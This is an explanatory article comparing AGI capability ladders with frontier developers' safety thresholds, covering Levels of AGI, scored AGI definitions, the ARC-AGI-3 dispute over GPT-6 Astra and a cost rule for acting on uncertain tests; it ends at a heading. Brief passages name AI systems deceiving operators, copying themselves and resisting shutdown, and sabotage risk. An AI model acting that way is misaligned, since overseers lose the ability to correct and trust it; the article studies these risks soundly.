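# AGI capability ladders and AI safety thresholds as two different design problems

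## The two kinds of scale and what each must do

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI system that is at least as capable as a person at most tasks. Two kinds of scale have developed around it. A capability ladder is an ordered set of levels that describes how able and how general AI systems are. Under the ladder, a developer has no duty to act when its model reaches a new level. A safeguard trigger is a stated level of capability that calls for protective action, such as tighter security or a later release, once a model has reached that level or its developer can no longer rule out that it has. Developers write triggers into their safety policies, usually one or more for each risk domain, an area in which a capability could cause severe harm. The main domains are biological weapons, cyberattack and automated AI research.

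Capability ladders and safety thresholds are easy to confuse because both sort AI systems by ability into named levels, but mistakes in them have quite different consequences. Placing a model one level too high on a ladder misleads readers, an error that a later edition can correct, while a threshold that takes effect too late can leave a dangerous model in public use without protection.

### Levels of AGI

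The most prominent ladder comes from researchers at Google DeepMind. *Position: Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) starts from nine existing definitions of AGI, which differ widely. The computer scientists Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig argued in 2023 that the best language models already were AGI, because they could discuss a wide range of topics and perform a wide range of tasks. OpenAI's charter reserves the term for "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", a definition no chatbot met in 2023. The paper proposes several levels instead of a single finishing line. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig's definition corresponds to level 1, OpenAI's to level 4, and many of the others to level 2.

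The scale rates systems on performance (depth) and generality (breadth). Performance is how well a system does a task compared with people, and generality is the range of tasks on which it performs that well. The narrow column is for systems that do one clearly defined task or set of tasks, and the general column is for systems that handle a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills.

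| Level | Performance | Narrow systems | General systems (September 2023) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, No AI | not applicable | calculator software | online marketplaces where people do small tasks by hand |
| 1, Emerging | equal to an unskilled person or somewhat better | simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2, Gemini |
| 2, Competent | at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Alexa | none |
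| 3, Expert | at least the 90th percentile of skilled adults | the image generator Dall-E 2 | none |
| 4, Exceptional | at least the 99th percentile of skilled adults | the chess computer Deep Blue, the Go program AlphaGo | none |
| 5, Superhuman | better than every human | AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins | none; the name for this cell is artificial superintelligence |

The percentiles refer only to people who have the skill in question. For writing in English, Morris and colleagues would compare a system with adults who are literate and fluent in English, so "Competent" is a higher bar than the average of all people. A general system is rated by its performance on most tasks, and it may score well above that rating in single abilities. In September 2023 the leading language models were Competent at writing short essays and simple code but still Emerging in mathematics and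 factual accuracy, so they are all rated level 1 overall. The September 2025 revision gave level 4 its present name (it used to be "Virtuoso") but did not change these ratings, so the last column doesn't show where the models of 2026 stand. Morris and colleagues also did not settle which tasks make up the general column, or what share of them a system must pass.

Six principles lie behind the design, and Morris and colleagues think that any definition of AGI should meet them:

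1. Judge a system by what it can do and leave aside the process by which it does it. Consciousness or human-like thinking is therefore no condition.
2. Count both generality and performance. A model that answers questions on every subject and often gets them wrong falls short.
3. Look at cognitive tasks, and at metacognitive ones such as learning a new skill or knowing when to ask for help. Physical work adds to a system's generality, but a system can be AGI without a body.
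4. Look at potential and disregard deployment. A demonstration is enough, since legal, social or ethical obstacles can keep an able system out of use.
5. Choose test tasks that resemble things people value in real life, a property that researchers call ecological validity, even where a simpler test would be easier to automate.
6. Describe the path to AGI in stages, much as the car industry does for self-driving vehicles.

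Because this ladder rates a system's potential, not its deployment, a rating gives only limited information about the harm the system may do in use. Morris and colleagues describe use on a separate scale with six levels of autonomy: no AI, AI as a tool, as a consultant, as a collaborator, as an expert, and as a fully autonomous agent. Greater capability makes higher autonomy possible, but people still choose how much to allow. Morris and colleagues also broadly match risks to capability levels. They expect job losses around Expert AGI and place the gravest dangers, such as a system that deceives its operators in pursuit of a wrong goal, at Exceptional AGI and above. They do not specify what a developer must do when a model reaches these levels.

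OpenAI had its own ladder for a time. Bloomberg reported in July 2024 that the company had presented five stages to its staff. From lowest to highest, they were chatbots, which can hold a conversation; "reasoners", which solve problems at a human level; agents, which take actions for a user; "innovators", which help with invention; and "organizations", which can do the work of a whole organisation. OpenAI placed itself at the first stage and close to the second. The stages describe kinds of work and have no percentiles, so they are easier to remember than those in Levels of AGI but harder to apply to a borderline case.

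### Thresholds in the safety policies

On 19 September 2023, around the time Morris and colleagues were finishing their paper, Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, with levels modeled on laboratory biosafety levels. Other companies followed. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve developers with such a policy, including Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Nvidia. These policies all use if-then commitments, in which the developer promises to have safeguard Y in place if a model can do X.

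Google DeepMind explains how it arrives at the "if". In Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), the company describes how it identifies the main foreseeable paths by which a model could lead to severe harm. It then works out the smallest set of capabilities that a model would need for this, and calls that set a Critical Capability Level. The word "critical" has a different sense at OpenAI, where it marks the higher of two thresholds. The main features of both policies, and of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) and OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) in their latest known versions, are these:

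| Developer | Version | Risk domains | Levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 3.4, effective 8 July 2026 | chemical and biological weapons; misaligned AI in high-stakes settings; automated research | four thresholds, unranked |
| OpenAI | 2, dated 15 April 2025 | biological and chemical weapons; cybersecurity; AI self-improvement | High and Critical in each domain |
| Google DeepMind | 3.1, dated 17 April 2026 | chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattack; harmful manipulation; machine-learning research and misalignment | Critical Capability Levels, with lower Tracked Capability Levels in some domains |

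A misaligned system pursues goals its makers did not intend. Anthropic's threshold for such systems depends partly on how the AI is used. It covers AI that an organisation relies on heavily and that has wide access to sensitive assets and some capacity for independent action and concealment. The same model without that access would fall outside the threshold.

OpenAI defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or economic damage of hundreds of billions of dollars. A model reaches High when it significantly increases an existing route to such harm, and Critical when it brings a meaningful risk of an unprecedented kind of threat. OpenAI gives a domain these thresholds only if the risk is plausible, measurable, severe, new compared with the tools of about 2021, and either immediate in its effects or impossible to remedy. Capabilities that fail one of these five tests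 but still look worrying, such as a model's ability to copy itself and resist shutdown, go on a research list.

Anthropic's lower threshold for weapons, for example, is AI that can "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds", such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain, and then use, chemical or biological weapons "with serious potential for catastrophic damages". OpenAI rates a model High here if it gives novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" that enables them "to create known biological or chemical threats". "Counterfactual" means compared with what the same novice could do with unlimited access to the tools of 2021.

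Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework in September 2025. AI News' *DeepMind expands Frontier Safety Framework with new AI risk domains* described the domain's Critical Capability Level as covering models that could "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviors in high-stakes contexts". The 2026 version keeps the domain, for manipulative capabilities that people might misuse "in ways that could reasonably result in large scale harm". OpenAI, by contrast, removed persuasion from its framework in 2025 because such risks did not fit its definition of severe harm, and it now handles them through its usage rules. Two leading developers thus disagree on whether similar abilities need a trigger at all.

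Morris and colleagues' ladder compares a system with skilled adults, while the two weapons thresholds compare what a person can do with and without the model. A model that matches the median trained biologist at a skill would be Competent in that skill on the ladder. A beginner using it may or may not be able to produce a weapon, since the beginner has to get through every step of the work, and the model may help a great deal with one step and hardly at all with another. OpenAI's tests follow five such steps: the idea, acquiring materials, growing larger quantities, formulating the agent and releasing it.

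Developers have tried to put numbers on the threshold for automated AI research. Anthropic considers it met if its models could replace its entire staff of research scientists and research engineers at no more than about five times the cost. It also considers the threshold met if it observes or expects AI progress at twice the normal rate, plausibly because AI is doing the research, in a way that seems likely to lead to still faster progress. In Anthropic's example of a normal year, computing power grows threefold and algorithms become three times as efficient, a ninefold gain in effective scale. Doubling the rate would fit two such years into one, for a gain of about 81-fold (9 × 9), not 18-fold. One of OpenAI's two tests for Critical self-improvement is a jump of one model generation in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. Applying these figures still requires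 someone to judge how fast progress would have been without AI, or what counts as a generation.

The "then" half of the commitment also varies. At OpenAI, a model that reaches High needs adequate safeguards before release and appropriate security during development. A Critical model needs safeguards during development too, and OpenAI's entries for that level call for a halt to further development until the company has specified what safeguards would be adequate. Google DeepMind uses security measures to protect a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, from theft, and deployment measures, such as monitoring, to counter misuse once people have access. At a Critical Capability Level, it also uses a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe enough for its stated use. For its lower weapons threshold, Anthropic plans to maintain or improve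 its ASL-3 (AI Safety Level 3) protections, which include automatic filters that block dangerous requests, access controls and outside attempts to break the safeguards. It lists these plans separately from its more ambitious recommendations to the industry.

### Which versions apply in December 2026

Developers revise these documents so often that a reader has to check the date before quoting a threshold. Anthropic (2026) keeps a public history of its policy with reasons for each change. Version 3.0, a complete rewrite, took effect on 24 February 2026, and three revisions followed by the end of May. Version 3.4 took effect on 8 July and was still the latest in mid-August. At that pace, another revision before December would not be surprising.

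Google DeepMind has moved more slowly. *The Frontier Safety Framework* dates its first version to 17 May 2024, its second to 4 February 2025 and its third to 22 September 2025, with version 3.1 at the top of its list as of late July 2026. The commentary *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* welcomes the new Tracked Capability Levels but criticises the framework for still relying on internal judgement with little outside accountability.

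OpenAI's position is less settled. Version 2 of its Preparedness Framework, dated April 2025, appears to still be in force in December 2026, with a successor in preparation. On 28 May 2026 OpenAI (2026) published a second document, the Frontier Governance Framework, to show how its practices fit new laws in California and the European Union, and called the Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach. On 18 August Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported that a rewrite was under way. Astra, a then unreleased model, had come close to the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. In *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September, OpenAI classified the model under the existing framework and linked to the April 2025 announcement. The posts on OpenAI's *Safety* page from 7 October to 9 November include no new framework.

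### Requirements for each kind of scale

A ladder has to let people recognise a level after a system has reached it. Morris and colleagues could rate Deep Blue, a 1990s chess computer, in 2023, and the delay did no harm because no decision depended on the rating. Ratings also have to be comparable across systems from different makers, which is why the ladder uses percentiles of human performance as a common unit. People outside the field should be able to follow it too. Morris and colleagues suggest that developers list a model's mixture of levels in its model card (the document that describes a model for its users), so that the public and policymakers get the same information.

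A trigger needs to fire early because developers take time to build and test safeguards. The test result at which action starts (the trigger level) therefore has to lie below the true capability at which serious harm becomes markedly more likely (the danger level). Google DeepMind sets "alert thresholds" for its Critical Capability Levels to warn it that a model may reach a level before the next full assessment. It also applies some protections before any model reaches a critical level, according to its announcement of the framework's third version (Google DeepMind, 2025). OpenAI starts work on safeguards when a model appears likely to cross a threshold, even without a formal finding.

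The next difficulty is measuring whether a model has crossed a threshold. OpenAI treats any single round of test results as a lower bound on what a model can do, since users may later find better ways to draw out its abilities. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out that Astra had reached Critical in cybersecurity. The firm finding came 25 days later. In February 2026, Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the company's threshold for automated AI research, but admitted that ruling this out with confidence was becoming harder and more subjective than it would like. It still published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model, which the policy then in force required only for models past the threshold. A trigger that required certainty would have delayed action in both cases.

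Lastly, a trigger must name an action. In 2025 OpenAI dropped the lower two of its framework's four levels (Low, Medium, High and Critical) because they had played no part in its safety work. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) describes the remaining two as thresholds that "map to specific operational commitments". The lower levels would have been worth keeping on a ladder, since they record where most models stand.

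| Scale | Requirement | In practice |
|---|---|---|
| Capability ladder | recognisable afterwards | observers can agree on the level of a finished system |
| Capability ladder | comparable across systems | one yardstick serves for models from different developers |
| Capability ladder | easy to communicate | a non-specialist can understand what a level means |
| Safeguard trigger | fires early | action starts while there is still time to build safeguards |
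| Safeguard trigger | tolerates uncertain measurement | doubt about a test result can be enough to start action |
| Safeguard trigger | names an action | the developer knows in advance what it has to do |

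## How a general level of AI capability is recognised and agreed

Placing an AI system on a capability ladder takes five steps: choosing the tasks, choosing the people to compare it with, deciding what share of the tasks it must pass, testing it, and reaching a verdict. Levels of AGI (Morris et al.) describes the human comparison group in some detail but leaves large parts of the other steps open, so two careful people can apply it to the same model and reach different results.

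### From tasks to a verdict

Morris and colleagues chose not to publish a benchmark, a standard set of test tasks, because they thought building one was very complex and wanted other organisations and disciplines to take part. They list what a benchmark should cover, including language, mathematics and logic, spatial reasoning, social skills, creativity and the ability to learn something new. They would include open-ended tasks that human judges may have to mark, because these are probably closer to real work than conventional AI tests. They also want to know whether a system can predict how well it will do at a task before it starts. They leave open whether a system should have to pass certain tasks whatever its other results.

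Morris and colleagues do not settle whether the skilled adults they compare AI with may use tools. They give the example of a self-driving car. Comparing it with a driver who has no modern safety aids would tell us little, because the real alternative is a driver who has them. By the same reasoning, we would compare a model doing office work with a professional who already uses AI, and that standard would rise whenever the tools improved.

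The paper describes the pass mark in two different ways. A Competent system has to match the median skilled adult on "most" cognitive tasks, and elsewhere Morris and colleagues would accept a system that passes "the majority" of a benchmark. Yet they expect the required share to be "a very high percentage", though probably below 100%, since no one person can do everything. A model that passes 60% of the tasks would qualify under the looser wording but not the stricter one. Morris and colleagues call the right share an open research question.

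A rating can also depend on test conditions. Morris and colleagues rate the image generator Dall-E 2 as Expert because it produces better pictures than most people can draw, but add that in practice it may be only Competent, since most users cannot write the prompts that bring out its best work. Their principle of judging potential supports the higher rating, but they also call for realistic testing, which supports the lower one.

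A level is easier to refute than to confirm. To show that a system has not reached a level, testers may need only one everyday task that people can typically do and the system cannot do adequately. To confirm a level, they need a broad set of tasks and must keep adding new ones, because nobody can list everything that a general intelligence could do. Morris and colleagues therefore call for a "living benchmark" with a procedure for agreeing on new tasks. They argue that the failures testers have not yet found will eventually be so specialised that they make no practical difference. Reaching that point takes a lot of testing, because a system that fails one common task in a hundred still has about a 5% chance of passing 300 such tasks drawn at random.

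The rule for refuting a level is hard to apply when the pass mark is below 100%. If a system can fail some tasks and keep its level, a single failure doesn't refute the level unless people regard that task as indispensable, and nobody has drawn up a list of indispensable tasks for Levels of AGI.

Readers have already drawn different conclusions from the paper. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) reports that Morris and colleagues placed current systems at "Competent" narrow AI, short of any level of genuine AGI. Morris and colleagues gave that rating for only a few tasks, and rated the systems Emerging AGI overall.

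### Three ways of reaching a verdict

Several groups have tried to close these gaps with a scored definition, a list of written criteria or a vote.

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) uses a score. It defines AGI as an AI that has at least the range and level of mental abilities of a well-educated adult. The list of abilities comes from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a model of human intelligence that psychologists built from over a century of statistical work on test results. It has ten broad abilities, each worth 10 percentage points, so a score of 100% means AGI. Each ability's points are divided among narrower skills. General knowledge, for example, has five parts worth 2 points each: common sense, science, social science, history and culture. One common-sense question is whether making a sandwich takes longer than baking bread. There is no fixed set of questions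 or automatic marking. Anyone can assess a model by hand and add the best tests available at the time.

| Ability (10 points each) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory: storing new information | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory: retrieving knowledge | 4 | 4 |
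| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

Because no ability can earn more than 10 points, a model cannot make up for poor memory with excellent mathematics. A system that could not store new information but had full marks in everything else would score 90% and would not count as AGI. Hendrycks and colleagues gave the ten abilities equal weight to reward breadth, and a different weighting could change totals below 100%. Marking by hand keeps the test from going out of date, but two assessors who choose different questions can score the same model differently.

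*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), a paper on how to judge claims about AGI, rates this approach highly for its long tradition of test construction and its precise reference group. It also notes that the definition does not state whether a system qualifies if it performs well only when a person prompts it. Morris and colleagues worried more broadly that psychological tests designed for people may not measure the same thing in a computer. Researchers should therefore first check that the tests are valid for computers.

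Metaculus, a website where people forecast future events, uses written criteria to decide when an event has happened. It has two questions about AGI. The easier one, on "weakly general AI", requires a single system that can do several things a typical college-educated person finds easy. In the version Metaculus (2023) published, one of these is passing a Turing test (a conversation in which judges try to tell the machine from a person) of the kind that would have won the silver medal of the Loebner Prize, a former chatbot competition.

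The harder question is about the "first general AI system". Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised*, which copies the question from another forecasting site, gives some of its criteria. A single system must meet all of them, and at least some humans must be able to do so too. One criterion is a two-hour Turing test in which participants can exchange text, images and audio, and judges are told to try to expose the machine.

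Metaculus' *When will the first artificial general intelligence system be devised* resolves when someone demonstrates such a system or when its developers state confidently and credibly that an existing system can meet the criteria. If people dispute this, the question's author and two AI experts chosen by the author decide by majority. The verdict can depend on a developer's own claim, and a system could meet every criterion without being what most people mean by AGI. Manifold's *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?*, a market on that second possibility, stood at 76%, but it had only seven traders, so the figure is weak evidence.

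*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, from the Forecasting Research Institute, counts AGI as having arrived when more than half of the institute's standing panel of experts and experienced forecasters agree that it exists. Under the panel's definition, a commercially available system must outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in that job, and must cost no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour. In the survey of April and May 2026, the median expert saw an 80% chance that the panel would agree on this before 2100. If it did, the expert's median date was 2050, with a 25% chance of agreement by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. These forecasts depend on how strictly future panelists will read the definition as well as on progress in AI.

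A footnote in the same publication gives a different definition, which requires the system to beat top human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks. In Levels of AGI, the 90th percentile is the Expert level, and beating the best humans is close to the Superhuman level.

| Method | Tasks | Human yardstick | Pass mark | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Levels of AGI | not fixed | percentiles of skilled adults | very high, probably below 100% | not specified |
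| Hendrycks and colleagues | ten mental abilities | a well-educated adult | 100% | any assessor |
| Metaculus, harder question | a short list, including a two-hour Turing test | at least some humans | every item | the developer or a demonstration, with a vote of three in disputes |
| Forecasting Research Institute | non-physical work in every mainly non-physical occupation | professionals at the 90th percentile in 2025 | 90% of tasks in each occupation | more than half of a panel |

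Nobody appears to have published a test of how far independent raters agree when they apply Levels of AGI to the same model. It would not be hard to have several people rate the same set of models separately and compare their agreement with what chance alone would produce. The nearest available figure is from a study of the panel behind the Forecasting Research Institute's survey. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that about half of the variation in the experts' forecasts came from disagreement between experts and half from each expert's own uncertainty. Forecasts should differ more than ratings of a finished system, so this is at most a hint that a vote could be close, though under the majority rule even a 51 to 49 split would produce a verdict.

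### GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3

In September 2026, people reached several verdicts within days from a single model and a single benchmark, ARC-AGI-3. The benchmark is a set of simple turn-based computer games without instructions, so the player has to explore, work out the goal and the rules, and then win. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmark, defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. The score therefore depends on how many actions a player needs. The foundation set the human baseline by testing about 500 members of the public and taking the median number of actions among those who completed each level.

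OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model scored 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with another. A harness is the software that gives a model the test, passes on its answers and controls what it can remember. ARC Prize's Standard harness is the same for all developers' models, and the model has to choose which notes to keep between steps. The Provider Adapter harness uses features that OpenAI built for its own models. It keeps the model's hidden reasoning between steps and condenses long histories to fit the model's memory.

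| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| xhigh | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| high | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| none | 35.2% | 96.7% |

With the adapter, the model scored at least 96.7% at every reasoning setting tested. Without the adapter, it scored 34 points below that even at the highest setting.

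OpenAI had argued for the adapter's features before Astra came out. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (OpenAI, July 2026) examines why the earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol did so badly. The Standard harness discarded the model's private reasoning after each action, so the model had to work out the game afresh every time. The harness also dropped the oldest part of the history once it exceeded 175,000 characters. When OpenAI's researchers kept the reasoning and summarised the history, the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. They consider these settings the fairer test because customers use the models with them.

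The meaning of "human level" on this test depends on which players are counted. In the July post, OpenAI's researchers estimated from the game logs that the average human tester scored 48%. ARC Prize's baseline counts only players who completed a level, which helps explain why the average is so far below 100%. If that estimate also holds for the non-public games on which ARC Prize tested Astra, the model beat the average tester even with the Standard harness. It matched the median of successful players only with the adapter. The estimate is OpenAI's own, and the company has an interest in a low human score.

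The interpretations differed more than the measurements. The launch announcement, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, stated that the model "saturates ARC-AGI-3" at 99.9% and left the harness to a footnote. Its results table set that figure beside 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol, a score from the Standard harness. The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* pointed out that the fair comparison was 62.7% with 7.8%, which is still a very large gain. At the launch OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, ended with the words "Welcome to the AGI era". OpenAI itself did not formally declare that it had built AGI, as Bauschard (2026) noted in *Did AGI Arrive Yesterday?*

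ARC Prize called the result a step change but said it was "not claiming that it is AGI". The foundation had said at the benchmark's launch that a perfect score would not prove AGI. The games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of what people do. The foundation also believes a future AGI should be able to solve the games with the Standard harness, because it considers deciding what to remember part of the ability under test. It now publishes both scores for each model, labelled.

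The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of claims about AI, accepted that the model was a real advance. In Marcus (2026), *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, he argued that the key question was how robust its new abilities were, and expected many problems with open-ended real-world tasks. Three days later, he estimated that Astra might meet one or two of the ten AGI criteria he had drawn up with the policy researcher Miles Brundage, according to Diario TI's *Jensen Huang afirma que Astra de OpenAI marca la llegada*. Marcus also co-wrote Hendrycks and colleagues' definition, which gives him a second standard he could apply.

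Part of this dispute is about what AGI refers to. The 99.9% is the relevant figure if it refers to a complete product, including its memory software, and the 62.7% if it refers to the model alone. The principle of judging potential supports the first reading. The Next Web also reported that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 cleared every level with a harness built by Nvidia, up from a score of 30.2%. The adapter's score therefore shows that current models can master these games with the right support, but it is less useful for comparing Astra with its rivals.

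Choosing a harness would not settle the rest of the disagreement. ARC Prize aims to measure the remaining gap between AI and AGI. A low score shows that a gap exists, but a perfect score shows only that this test can no longer detect one. The AI researcher Toby Walsh similarly said in Information Age's *OpenAI says the AGI era is here* that the benchmark measures fluid intelligence, the ability to deal with new problems, and that there may never be a single test for all of general intelligence.

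Some observers fitted the evidence to a verdict they had already reached. In *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*, Forrester, a consulting firm, announced that Astra met the first of four AGI stages it had defined in August 2025. Defining the criteria beforehand is good practice, but Forrester graded the model against its own wording and sells the report that contains that wording. It also uses "competent" for a system that works within a specific domain under close supervision, which *Levels of AGI* would classify as narrow.

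### What later evidence adds

Launch-day figures are provisional. The Next Web, citing Fortune's comparison of archived pages, reported that OpenAI changed five published metrics after the launch. Astra's hallucination rate, the share of cases in which it made things up, went from 4.2% to 2% and back. A competing Anthropic model's score on a set of hard mathematics problems fell from 87.8% to 78%, then settled at 83%. Two Stanford researchers, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, criticised the habit of rerunning tests under different conditions until the number improves. Vincent Sunn Chen of the data company Snorkel AI replied that scores often move in the last hours before a release, and suggested that companies explain each revision.

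Outside testers reduce this problem because they test all models the same way. One such firm, Artificial Analysis, gave Astra 61 on its general index, the same as the model it replaced and five points behind Anthropic's best. The test that showed the largest leap was therefore a poor guide to the model's performance across a wider range of work.

Time also allows checks for contamination, which occurs when a model's training included the test material or its answers. OpenAI ran such a check on Astra's ability to turn known software flaws into working attacks. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, an existing test, but 39% on a new version that could not have been built much earlier because it used only flaws from the previous three months. GPT-5.6 Sol fell from 78.5% to 5.5%. Some of the drop may reflect harder flaws in the new version, so it does not directly measure contamination, but it does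 show that a perfect score on old material can overstate a model's ability.

Use reveals weaknesses that no tester thought to look for. A living benchmark would grow as people report common tasks that the model fails and testers add them, and the rating then holds or falls. Months of ordinary use can answer Marcus's question about robustness better than any launch-day test.

Without agreed rules for recognising AGI, people give different dates for its arrival. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig put it in 2023 or earlier. Early in 2026 an essay in Nature claimed that AGI had already arrived, and Marcus replied in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated* that the claim confused benchmark scores with real-world flexibility. In March Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told a podcaster that AGI "has already been achieved", as Kahn (2026) reported in *Nvidia's Jensen Huang says 'We've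 achieved AGI.'* In September Huang announced its arrival again, this time with Astra, which OpenAI had trained on Nvidia's chips. Marcus asked whether Huang had a financial incentive to do so (Fortune, 2026). Brockman was more tentative, predicting in Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* that people looking back in a couple of years will place the creation of AGI at "about this time".

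Once a system has met the criteria, the Metaculus question resolves to the day on which someone first publicly described the system and its capabilities, even if the judges took much longer to decide. Under the same rule, if testers agreed in 2028 that a model from 2026 had reached Competent AGI, they could record the date as 2026. This keeps comparisons with other models valid and the trend over time correct, and it allows forecasts made in 2025 to be scored fairly.

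To reach a verdict years later, testers must still be able to run the old model with its original harness and settings, and they need a fixed human baseline to compare it with. The Forecasting Research Institute therefore tied its definition to how professionals performed in 2025. Without such a date, a panel voting in 2040 might compare the system with professionals who have worked alongside AI for fifteen years.

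## Deciding to act when a miss costs more than a false alarm

Observers can wait years before they decide whether a system from 2026 was AGI. A developer has to decide before release whether to add safeguards to a model, and its tests are often inconclusive. It can raise a false alarm by adding safeguards to a model that has not reached the danger level, or miss by failing to add them to one that has. How sure the developer must be before it acts depends on how much worse one mistake is than the other.

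### The rule

Let F be the cost of a false alarm, M the cost of a miss and p the probability that the model is dangerous. If the developer acts, it loses F whenever the model is in fact safe, an average loss of (1 − p) × F. If it doesn't act, it loses M whenever the model is dangerous, an average loss of p × M. Acting is the cheaper choice when

p × M > (1 − p) × F, or, rearranged, p > F / (F + M).

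If a miss and a false alarm are equally bad, the bar for acting is 50%, and the developer should go with whichever possibility is more likely. That rule suits a descriptive claim, such as that a model has reached level 2 of a ladder. If a miss is 50 times as bad as a false alarm, the bar falls to 1/51, or about 2%. The developer should then add safeguards whenever the chance of danger is above that bar, even if the model is very probably harmless.

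M covers only the harm that the safeguards would prevent, minus any losses they cause. If they would prevent only half of the possible harm, M is about half as large, and the probability needed to justify using them rises from 2% to about 4%. The case for using safeguards at a small probability is therefore weaker when they work poorly. Poor safeguards may be a reason to hold the model back altogether, which is a different action with a higher F and a higher M.

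### What a test result adds

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose that 5% of new models are dangerous, and that a test flags 95% of the dangerous models and clears 80% of the safe ones. For 2,000 models, the results are:

| | Flagged | Cleared | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous models | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Safe models | 380 | 1,520 | 1,900 |
| Total | 475 | 1,525 | 2,000 |
| Share that is dangerous | 20% | 0.3% | 5% |

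A flagged model has only a 20% chance of being dangerous, although the test is fairly accurate. The test wrongly flags a fifth of safe models, and safe models outnumber dangerous ones by 19 to 1, so four in five alarms are false. Acting on every alarm is still correct if M is 50 times F, because 20% is far above the 2% bar. A cleared model has a 0.3% chance of being dangerous, which is below the bar, so the developer can release it without the extra safeguards.

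Following the test greatly reduces the developer's losses. If the developer protected all 2,000 models, it would lose 1,900 F in false alarms, and if it protected none, it would lose 100 M, or 5,000 F, in misses. If it follows the test, it loses 380 F in false alarms and 5 M, or 250 F, in misses, for a total of 630 F. A 5% chance of danger is already above the bar, so a developer without a test should protect every model. The test helps by identifying models that do not need protection.

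Nobody knows the exact ratio of M to F, but the decision does not require it. Acting on a flagged model is right whenever M is more than 4 times F. Releasing a cleared model without safeguards is right as long as M is less than 304 times F. The developer should therefore follow the test result if the ratio is between 4 and 304, and it does not matter whether the ratio is 30 or 100.

If the test flags fewer than about 70% of the dangerous models, perhaps because the testers put too little effort into elicitation, the chance that a cleared model is dangerous is still above the 2% bar. The same is true if the share of dangerous models rises above about 24%, even if the test is as good as before. A clean result from the same test is therefore less reassuring as models become more capable, and the developer needs either a better test or safeguards by default. Choosing a safety margin means deciding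 how far to lower the trigger level to allow for such errors.

In a real case, the 5% is somebody's judgement, because the model is not a random draw from a large pool. Two careful people could start from 2% and 15% and reach different conclusions from the same test.

### Anthropic and Claude Opus 4

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under its ASL-3 protections, which it had never applied to a model before. Its policy at the time put the burden of proof on showing that a model was safe. Anthropic explained that it had to apply stricter protections to a model that reached a threshold, and also to one it had not yet determined to be sufficiently far below that threshold.

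Anthropic wrote in *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) that it "could not rule out the need for the ASL-3 Standard" for Claude Opus 4. Its evidence was suggestive. Opus 4 did clearly better than the earlier Claude Sonnet 3.7 on some tasks that stand in for weapons work, including tasks about acquiring viruses, and some outside testers reported that it performed qualitatively differently from any model they had tried. Anthropic judged that Claude Sonnet 4, a sister model that had improved less, did not approach the threshold. The company was still studying whether Opus 4 needed the protections when it released the model, and remarked that a model's status takes longer to determine the closer it is to a threshold.

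Anthropic did several things that kept F low. Its new filters initially covered only biological weapons, and in pre-launch tests they added a "moderate" amount of computing. Vetted organisations could obtain exemptions. Anthropic also reserved the right to return to its earlier protections if it found that Opus 4 had not crossed the threshold, whereas nobody can take back stolen model weights. It also expected to learn from running the system, so even a false alarm would have helped it prepare for the next model.

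The distinction between acting and claiming confused some readers. The announcement called the step a "precautionary and provisional action". A commenter on the forum post *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* asked how Anthropic distinguished a model that had reached ASL-3 from one that it treated as if it had. Under the rule, claiming that a model has reached ASL-3 means that it is more likely than not past the threshold, while treating it as if it had requires only a much lower probability.

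### OpenAI and ChatGPT agent

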